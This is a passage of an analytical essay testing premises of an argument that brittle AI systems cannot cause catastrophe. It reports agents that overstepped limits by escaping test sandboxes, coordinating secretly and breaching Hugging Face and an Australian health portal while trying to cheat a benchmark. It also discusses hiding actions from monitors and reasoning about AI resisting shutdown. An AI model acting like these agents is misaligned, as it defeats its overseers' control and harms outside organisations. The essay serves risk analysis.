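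But the formula assumes that the attempts stop as soon as people catch a failure. Suppose people catch one failure in ten but react so slowly that another 100 attempts happen before the shutdown. The overall chance of a success then rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent, and with another 1,000 attempts it rises to 64 percent. A thousand copies running in parallel could make that many attempts very quickly.

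The formula also assumes that the stop is permanent. If people pause the attempts and later let the same system resume under the same conditions, each series carries its own 1 percent chance of success, and ten series give about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. A developer may use the pause to improve the system's conduct or the monitoring, but a system that learns from its failures would have a higher p the next time, and one that learns what exposed it would also have a lower d.

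### Sixty-eight days at OpenAI

An incident in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence about detection. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI system can find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents in this test broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and were not trying to cause a catastrophe.

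Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on the test. About 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

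The first sign came long before the attack, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. On May 26, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how much it mattered. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

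On July 4, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. OpenAI's security team investigated, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. By July 8, the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. They attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19, and the company traced the attack to its own agents a day later. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

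The decisive alert came 68 days after the first note and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. People had noticed something at least three times before the attack. But in the formula, d is the chance that catching a failure ends the series. For that to happen, somebody has to understand the sign, and the response has to stop every copy and keep them all stopped. If each of these three things happened half the time, d would be one in eight, however good the alarms were. In late May and on June 27, the people who saw the signs did not understand them. In early July, the response was real but held for only a few days.

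The incident also weakens the assumption that attempts are independent, because the agents shared what they learned. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. Sharing can make long plans much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each so hard that a single agent manages it 1 percent of the time. One agent working alone has almost no chance of completing the plan. If 700 agents all try each step, and whoever succeeds passes the solution on, at least one of them solves a given step 99.9 percent of the time, and the whole plan works about 96 percent of the time. This figure is idealised, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. The real agents also got in one another's way, for example by blocking a queue that others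 needed. Still, a group of unreliable agents that can share its successes may be much more reliable than any of its members.

The agents' failures did not make them stop, either. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The agents' failures on the intended route were highly systematic, and they responded by looking for other routes, including through other companies' systems. The 10 percent ceiling in the earlier table applies only if a system that cannot succeed in one way has no other way to try.

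Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had found them. They spent days breaking into systems without improving their scores. The brittleness argument predicts this kind of mistake, but the agents still got into Hugging Face.

The same events can be read more hopefully, because the long delay in July was at least partly a result of choices that a developer can change. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since it comes from the company itself, which improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

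### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

The second incident took even longer to come to light. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal.

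The damage seems to have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal held national totals for healthcare use and no individual medical records. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient data, deleted anything or kept its access.

The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI had documented it by August 12, after searching through billions of training and test runs. On September 10, it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time.

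OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the intrusion, and the victim learned of it 84 days after it happened. If the agent had been one of many making repeated attempts, nothing on the Australian side would have stopped them in that time. One incident cannot show what share of intrusions go unnoticed, because undetected intrusions cannot be counted. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has since reviewed unauthorised activity by its agents and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by late October, which suggests that this was not a freak case.

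Neither incident closely resembles an attempt at catastrophe. An agent that spreads a disease or shuts down a power grid would attract attention faster than one that copies some statistics. But people might notice only the final step, when it would be too late to stop the attack. The preparation for a large attack could look much like these two incidents, and a system trying to stay hidden would presumably attract less attention than the agents whose activity crashed OpenAI's shared service on July 4.

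### Pauses of two weeks and eleven days

OpenAI paused some of its work once it understood what had happened. On July 20, it shut down the service that runs its agents' isolated environments during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. However, smaller training runs, some research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

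In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1, 11 days later. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses and reached the live internet, so two months of extra security after July had not closed every route. OpenAI then fixed those weaknesses. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two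 organisations had not verified this.

After these pauses, OpenAI resumed under different conditions, and the most important change is probably the speed of its response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new rules. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers.

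If this works as intended, the time between the first unauthorised internet access and the decisive alert would fall from 54 days to an hour. At a steady rate of attempts, that would cut the number made in the meantime by a factor of about 1,300. No other change in this section would strengthen the fourth premise as much. But this one applies only to one company's models, and only to behaviour that its monitors flag. It does nothing about a stolen model or an openly available one that anyone can run without monitoring.

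titotal expected a failed attack to frighten people into much stronger measures, such as bans on most AI development. The response to these incidents was milder. Australia set up a task force, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. A mild response to a mild incident is not strong evidence against titotal, though, since nobody died and both companies recovered.

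### Many ways for a civilisation to fail

The claim that one success is enough is easy to confuse with Nate Soares's claim that ruin from AGI is "disjunctive". In logic, a disjunctive statement is true if any one of its parts is true. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, means that a civilisation can fail in many ways, not that any one of many attacks might work. In his view, a lot of things have to go right for humanity to survive. For instance, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the teams that build AGI have to work well, and countries have to coordinate.

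The arithmetic in Soares's argument is the same as for the 50-step plan in the brittleness argument, except that humanity, rather than the AI system, has the long and fragile plan. If survival required five independent things, each with a 60 percent chance, the chance of getting all five would be 0.6^5, or about 8 percent.

Soares accepts that the requirements are not independent. A civilisation that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too, and a very good technical solution could make up for poor coordination. Multiplying the separate chances therefore gives too low a figure for survival. He still put the chance of ruin above 90 percent because he thinks humanity's general competence is low, citing the American government's response to Covid. The missed alert of June 27 and the unread email in Canberra are small examples of low competence, while the faster monitoring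 since August is some evidence against his view.

Either claim could be true without the other. A single success by an AI system might be enough for a catastrophe even in a very competent civilisation, whose survival would depend on making attempts rare and catching them early. And a civilisation might fail at most of Soares's requirements but survive because the hostile systems it produced could not complete their attempts. One critic objected that Soares's list assumes an early hostile AI would defeat humanity. Brittleness is a reason to doubt that assumption, but how strong a reason depends on how p compares with d, and Soares gives no figures for either.

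## Are the failures themselves harmless?

The fifth premise of the brittleness argument is that a system's failures do little harm. Whether that is true depends on what the system does once its heuristics stop working.

An AI system whose heuristics fail may stop, like a delivery robot that halts in front of an unfamiliar obstacle and waits for help. Stopping is harmless as long as nobody needs the system to keep going. A factory robot can halt safely at almost any moment, but the software that balances supply and demand on a power grid has to keep running.

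A system may also act erratically, meaning it keeps acting but to no purpose. When faced with detours, for example, the shortest-paths taxi model kept giving directions that no car could follow. Or a system may competently pursue the wrong goal, like the agent in the video game CoinRun that ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect.

An AI that pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. The designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to specify a safe objective. The paper also gives conditions under which limiting the agent's capability averts the catastrophe and can even make the agent useful. This supports the brittleness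 argument, because brittleness limits capability in unfamiliar situations. But today's AI systems usually stop learning before people use them, and they do not explicitly optimize such an objective during use. Whether they behave as if they did is an open question.

Erratic behaviour can be destructive without any skill at all, so it matters which kind of failure capable systems are prone to.

### How consistent are a model's mistakes?

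Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. They divided a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers to the same task scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

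error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a machine should dispense 10 millilitres of a medicine. The table shows three faulty machines.

| Doses (ml) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The top two machines' errors have the same average size, but one makes the same error every time, while the other makes varying errors every time that average out to zero.

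Statisticians usually measure variance by training a model repeatedly and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one finished model at least 30 times on each question. In the multiple-choice tests, they used ten different sets of worked examples and ran the model three times with each. Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so they compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, using a version of the variance formula for probabilities. Two other versions gave similar results.

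The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now several generations old. They answered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, answered questions about risky AI behaviour, such as whether they would resist disconnection, and repaired real software. For the repairs, the researchers recorded which of a program's automated tests each attempt passed.

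In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. When the researchers instead told the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think the extra reasoning may help a model notice and correct its mistakes.

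The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were about as inconsistent or more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a simple program that steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

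Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency, as theory predicts. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. A system that acts in the world can rarely use this remedy, because it can't undo a step and average 32 attempts. Without some such correction, variance tends to build up over a long series of actions.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for models trained toward a badly chosen objective, because they believe the objectives in their tests matched what the developers wanted. In such models, they worry that the resulting bias would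 come to dominate, because greater capability would shrink the other sources of error. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test fit that exception better than the example of the distracted plant operator.

### What the share leaves out

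LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't measure the total error. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but it makes hardly any errors, and it could still consistently pursue harmful goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

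Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can also rise while bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.2 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.2 to 0.03, total error drops by 90%, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Estimating the harm from a model's failures therefore requires knowing the total error and how much harm each failure does.

Another of RobertM's objections concerns the small transformers. The smallest ones had a large bias because they lost the path and stalled, not because they aimed at another target. The drop in bias with size therefore shows growing ability, and RobertM thinks it provides almost no evidence about the goals of very capable systems. A commenter defending the paper replied that it is still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching targets in general.

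The comparison of longer and shorter attempts has a weakness too. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can make several look plausible. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering.

Error-incoherence also combines failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for information it needs, or wrongly weigh two conflicting principles. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would fix only the first of these. The difference matters for safety because a model that has lost track of a prohibition may still be good at everything else. If it loses track of the prohibition in one run out of ten, its behaviour is inconsistent across runs, but in that one run it may competently pursue an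 end that its users had ruled out.

The commenter considered a similar case, a system that picks a goal at random and then pursues it. The commenter argued that such a system would be unstable, because whatever made it forget yesterday's goal would probably make it change course again tomorrow. That argument is reasonable for plans that take weeks, but instability offers less protection against a harmful action that takes an hour.

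The same commenter argued that a skilled system with the wrong goal would usually know its best move and make it every time, so inconsistent failures are evidence against the idea that an AI can stay skilled after it stops behaving well. RobertM answered that a system hiding its goals would look friendly, and perhaps inconsistent, while anyone was measuring it. Another reader noted that the best strategy is sometimes random, as when a poker player has to bluff unpredictably. The commenter conceded that the results should be described as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

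In a reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism. The word "coherence" had caused confusion because people also use it to mean how few errors a model makes, or how closely the errors within a single run resemble each other. The study measured only whether errors agree across separate runs. The researcher also accepted that parts of the text had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence".

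Despite these objections, the finding about longer reasoning still accurately describes how those models behaved, though its cause is uncertain. Even the strongest version of the finding doesn't support the fifth premise. Nobody in the dispute claimed that inconsistent failures are harmless, and the original blog post warned that unpredictable AI is still dangerous and that industrial accidents can do serious harm.

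### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A real accident shows how much harm a purposeless failure can do. On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million through a fault in its trading software. The software was an ordinary program with no AI and no goals, so its skill cannot explain the damage.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, reconstructs the events. Knight had a program that filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once made Power Peg stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

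In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In response to 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion worth of some stocks and bet $3.15 billion against others.

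The fault resembles brittleness under distribution shift, because Power Peg had worked in the program Knight wrote it for and broke when the program around it changed. There was no skill for the change to degrade, but the code was still authorized to trade in Knight's name at computer speed.

The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million cap, which could have contained the damage, but Knight had not connected the cap to anything that could stop the orders. Staff were supposed to notice a breach on a monitoring screen, which did not display the cap and fell behind when trading was heavy. The combined positions reached $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the cap. At the same loss per dollar of position, an automatic stop at $2 million would have limited the total loss to about $140,000. Staff were also warned earlier, when an internal system began sending them emails that mentioned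 Power Peg at about 8 a.m. It sent 97, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

The difference between $140,000 and $460 million comes from what the program could do before a person or another program intervened, not from how clever it was. So when a system fails erratically, its permissions determine how much damage it can do. Skill matters indirectly, because a skilled system may obtain permissions that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Brittleness makes that less likely. But people also grant permissions freely, especially to systems with a good record, and a system that runs on heuristics can have an excellent record as long as its work stays familiar.

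Knight's accident also complicates the contrast between industrial accidents and consistent errors. The eighth server made the same mistake with every order it received, so its error would be nearly all bias by the measure of Hägele and colleagues. Yet the failure was plainly an accident, and the server was not pursuing a wrong goal. A consistent failure may come from a wrong goal, from inability or, as at Knight, from a missing counter.

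Consistency matters more for the scale of an accident than for its cause. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a system, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and there is almost no chance of fifty failing on the same day. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, all thousand copies fail together on about one day in a hundred, and none fail on the other days. High error-incoherence would therefore be some reassurance about catastrophes that require many systems to fail together, but not about those that a single copy could cause because it controls something dangerous. This reassurance is probably the strongest support the study offers for the fifth premise.

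The Knight accident was far from the kind of catastrophe this debate is about. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent, but some traders gained from the distorted prices while others lost. Knight later agreed to pay the SEC $12 million to settle charges over its poor safeguards. A similar failure in a system that controlled weapons or a city's water supply could do harm that money would not repair. How many AI systems have that kind of control depends on the people who deploy them, not on whether the systems are brittle.

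### The doomed climber

If failures do harm in proportion to what a system controls, an early failure should do less harm than a late one. Brittleness might then protect people by making systems fail while they are still weak. The strongest version of this idea comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, but one from much higher would kill her.

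They apply the same reasoning to safety measures for AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. For them, this means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

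It follows that people should not take such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject.

A brittle system breaks down in unfamiliar situations, so it fails sooner. Repairing its weak spots lets it get further before it fails. We could then weaken the fifth premise to the claim that early failures are harmful, but less harmful than the later ones they replace.

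This argument depends mostly on the assumption that a failure is certain to happen eventually. Suppose the damage an AI failure would do doubles every year, and a safety measure delays the first failure from year 3 to year 6. The failure is then eight times as bad. If it is certain either way, the measure makes things worse. But if the measure also reduces the chance of any failure from certainty to less than one in eight, it makes things better on average. A LessWrong reader asked whether the paper simply assumed its conclusion, which is a fair question about its assumption that failure is certain.

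Cappelen and colleagues argue that failure is certain because safety can't keep up with growing power. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, whose reliability has a realistic limit. Safety also gets harder the closer it has to come to perfection, much as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye is more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage takes no such precision, because great power used at random will do plenty of it. In their view, using AI to protect against AI would not help for long, because chance would sooner or later give the dangerous side the advantage.

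Their remark about random damage counts against the idea that erratic failures are harmless, and Knight's servers support it on a small scale. The remark is less convincing as a claim about every kind of catastrophe. A random change to a virus is more likely to weaken it than to make it deadlier, and random commands to a thousand machines may partly cancel out. Random action is most dangerous where people have already built something destructive and connected it to a computer.

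One way to escape the argument is to limit the harm a failure causes. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could do this reliably enough for a very powerful system, since undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. But they accept that some measures are hard to fit into their argument, such as handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up and also let her catch herself if she falls. An automatic cap on trading is similar, because it would have let Knight use faster software while limiting the losses from any fault, so a later failure need not have been worse.

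Another LessWrong reader objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure proposed by people such as Yudkowsky, stopping the development of more powerful AI. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber where she is. The reader is therefore rejecting the third premise, at least for that measure. Cappelen and colleagues do mention the possibility that people might choose not to develop very powerful systems, but leave it for further work. If people did stop, the case for preferring an early failure would largely disappear, because there would be no worse failure later.

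An early failure could also be useful because people learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues use a climbing analogy to reply that each new climb raises the same problem, and that fallible institutions may apply the lessons too slowly. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks one bad fall would end all climbing. That view is close to the proposal in *AI Survival Stories* to use AI accidents to win support for a ban.

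In response to that related proposal, Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that work on preventing small accidents also teaches people how to prevent large ones, so allowing the small ones means losing those lessons as well as suffering the immediate harm. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. The strategy also fails if the accidents don't happen, for example because a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to win. Their first point bears most directly on brittleness. If developers learn by repairing small failures, they don't have to choose between a weak system that fails early and a strong one that fails late.

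How much developers learn from a failure depends on whether they can find its cause. Investigators traced Knight's loss to one server, one reused signal and a counter moved seven years earlier. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies claims that AI developers instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without discovering what caused it. Its example is sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after several widely reported cases of harm. Similarly, training KataGo against the known ring attack left it open to a slightly different one.

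The claim is too broad for the failures of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators read the agents' messages and reconstructed much of what the agents had done and why, and OpenAI changed its monitoring as a result. These changes improved the systems around the models, as connecting Knight's $2 million cap to an automatic stop would. They can limit the damage from the next failure even if nobody knows which part of the network will cause it.

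## Why might skill survive in new situations when good conduct does not?

The sixth and last premise of the brittleness argument is that a system's skill does not outlast its good conduct. Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a hospital and runs into a shortage unlike anything in its training. Its skill and its good conduct may each hold or fail, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Good conduct holds | Good conduct fails |
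|---|---|---|
| Skill holds | The agent finds another supplier and asks for approval | The agent breaks into another hospital's account and diverts a delivery |
| Skill fails | The agent orders the wrong drug and reports that it is unsure | The agent sends out senseless orders without permission |

The top-right outcome is skilled misconduct. According to the sixth premise, it never happens in unfamiliar situations, because skill fails wherever good conduct fails. An agent that has lost its skill can still do damage, as Knight Capital's trading software did, but only with the powers it already has, whereas a skilled agent can acquire new ones.

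The frequency of skilled misconduct depends on how often skill and good conduct each fail, and how often they fail together. Suppose skill fails in 90 percent of unfamiliar situations and good conduct fails in 20 percent. If conduct fails only where skill also fails, skilled misconduct never happens. If the failures are independent, it happens in 2 percent of these situations. If conduct fails wherever skill survives, skilled misconduct happens in 10 percent. So the premise can be false even if skill is much more fragile than good conduct.

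Now suppose skill improves until it fails in only 10 percent of unfamiliar situations, while conduct still fails in 20 percent. There are then too few failures of skill to coincide with every failure of conduct:

share with skilled misconduct ≥ share where conduct fails − share where skill fails

Skilled misconduct now happens in at least 10 percent of situations, and in 18 percent if the failures are independent.

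The argument's first premise is that training produces heuristics instead of general procedures. If so, a system's good conduct probably consists of heuristics too, such as refusing requests that mention a poison or asking before deleting a file. If heuristics tend to break in unfamiliar situations, these should as well. The sixth premise then requires the heuristics behind the system's skill to break in every situation where the heuristics behind its good conduct break.

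### Hunger, condoms and the sharp left turn

Soares makes the best-known case against the sixth premise, claiming that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects some team to build an AI whose skill extends so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology and threatens the world more or less on its own. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's good conduct will turn out to be shallow and not carry over with its skill.

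His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an individual's genes, and it produced apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants became able to reason about spreading their genes but did not adopt it as their purpose. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. But their skills were general enough to get them to the moon, even though natural selection had never rewarded building rockets.

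Soares also imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games and simulations. OpenMind teaches the AI to pursue goals that people describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. It also trains the AI out of wishful thinking, the habit of concluding that bad situations are unlikely. Soares expects the lesson against wishful thinking to survive the left turn and the lesson about accepting removal to fail. Wishful thinking and shutdown both get in the way of almost any goal, so a capable system has its own reasons to avoid wishful thinking and to resist shutdown.

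He compares skill to a well that training can slide into from many directions, because the same lessons about thinking accurately are useful almost everywhere. But those lessons don't determine what the system will use its skill for, and nothing comparable pulls it toward the goals its developers intended.

Language models that answer moral questions well don't reassure Soares. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he points out, but that doesn't make enhanced chimps more likely than enhanced squirrels to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of their genes. He concedes that his view is hard to test in advance, because he expects systems to look well behaved until the left turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that became very capable without such a turn, though he can't say in advance which abilities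 would count.

### A logarithm that starts with 2

A more recent form of the argument explains why skill might recover from its flaws when good conduct does not. Suppose most logarithm problems in a model's training data happened to have answers starting with 2. The model learns to calculate logarithms, but also learns a heuristic that favours 2 as the first digit. Later it uses a logarithm in software that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation gives absurd results. The model looks for the error, finds it in the logarithm, and repeats the calculation without the heuristic.

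Suppose the people who rated a model's answers in training slightly preferred flattery. The model learned to be kind, but also to make people emotionally dependent on it. If it later notices this tendency in itself, no simulation will give absurd results that expose the tendency as an error. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, and it might just as well decide to drop the kindness. It would try to adopt the values its trainers intended if it already wanted to, but the trainers would first have had to instil that desire accurately.

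People show the same difference. An adrenaline rush helped our ancestors escape from tigers but can ruin a maths exam, so students learn to calm themselves. Contraception lets people satisfy their sex drive without reproducing, but few people see that as a fault in themselves to fix.

Developers' mistakes during training also tend to harm skill less than good conduct. Almost any data makes a model more skilled. If an engineer accidentally replaces a set of weather records with the Spanish Wikipedia, the model still learns something useful. Even cheating on an automatic test can take skill, and training then reinforces the skill along with the cheating. Good conduct, however, depends on supervision that rewards the right thing. Graders may reward agreeable answers over sincere ones, in which case training favors flattery over sincerity before the model encounters any unfamiliar situation.

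Critics reply that developers correct bad conduct too. Developers ask people which answers are better, penalise harmful behaviour and work hard to produce examples of safe conduct, and AI systems can help them produce more. A model that insults its users gets a low score, just as one that miscalculates does.

This reply is right about situations that developers anticipate or happen to observe. Skill and good conduct differ when nobody is checking. A wrong logarithm makes a bridge simulation go wrong whether or not a person is watching, but a broken promise may have no consequence that the model can detect.

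However, the argument is much stronger for some skills than for others. A system gets quick correction for errors in programming, but slow correction or none for errors in long-term political judgement. Its political judgement gets little more correction than its values do, so the argument gives little reason to expect this judgement to outlast its good conduct. There is much more reason to worry about attacks on computers, where feedback is fast.

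### Different ends with the same training record

An agent that intends to obey its developers and an agent that intends to get high ratings may do the same things throughout training. If the two aims call for different actions in only 1 in 10,000 situations, there is about a 90 percent chance that a thousand training situations will include none of them. In unfamiliar conditions, the two aims may conflict all the time. Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system stays competent in such conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

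On its own, this doesn't distinguish conduct from skill, because many ways of subtracting also give the right answers on every training example and wrong answers elsewhere. It counts against the sixth premise only when combined with the point about correction. A wrong method of subtracting leads to inconsistent results, which can reveal the error, but an agent with the wrong aim may find that its plans work very well.

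People who agree with Soares sometimes also argue from simplicity. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and they think intelligence rests on a few general principles while human values are complicated and partly arbitrary. Training would then produce something close to general intelligence before anything close to human values. But nobody has measured how complex intelligence or human values are, and language models have so far learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text.

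### Applying the case to a bundle of heuristics

Soares makes his claim only about systems whose skill already works far outside their training. Someone who believes the brittleness argument can accept this claim and reply that no such system will exist. They would then disagree about the third premise, that heuristics will keep failing as systems improve. But parts of his argument may also apply to a system that relies only on heuristics.

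Training can correct a system's mistakes without giving it a general procedure. Heuristics that lead to bad predictions lose influence, and better ones replace them. If developers train a system on an enormous variety of tasks, it acquires a large collection of heuristics that together cover a wide range of situations. Developers also have commercial reasons to invest more in skill than in conduct, and data about the world in general are cheaper than careful human judgements about what a system should do. A system's heuristics for skill could therefore cover many more situations than its heuristics for conduct.

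A situation can be familiar in one respect and unfamiliar in another. An agent might have practised on thousands of computer networks but learned good conduct only from conversations. A new company's network would then resemble its technical training but not its training in conduct. *Broadening the training set for alignment* raises a similar concern, that good conduct will generalize badly if a system meets a wider range of situations than its training covered. It proposes widening that training, partly by including examples of reasoning about goals. If that works, developers have some control over whether skill or conduct fails first.

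The point about different ends is harder to apply to a system made only of heuristics, because it has no separate aim that could be right or wrong. But such a system can still commit skilled misconduct, because different cues trigger different heuristics. Suppose one heuristic is to look for a password whenever a task requires one, and another is to stay out of folders marked "private". At a company that marks such folders "restricted", the agent still looks for passwords but no longer stays out of those folders, because the label that triggered the second heuristic is missing.

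Self-correction looks like the weakest part of the case for such a system, because a system can correct only the mistakes it can detect. KataGo, for example, did not detect the threat to its ring of stones until it was too late.

An agent can recover from many failures with one heuristic, which is to try another way when something doesn't work. This works in nearly all computing environments because they report errors, but few of them report that an agent has broken a rule.

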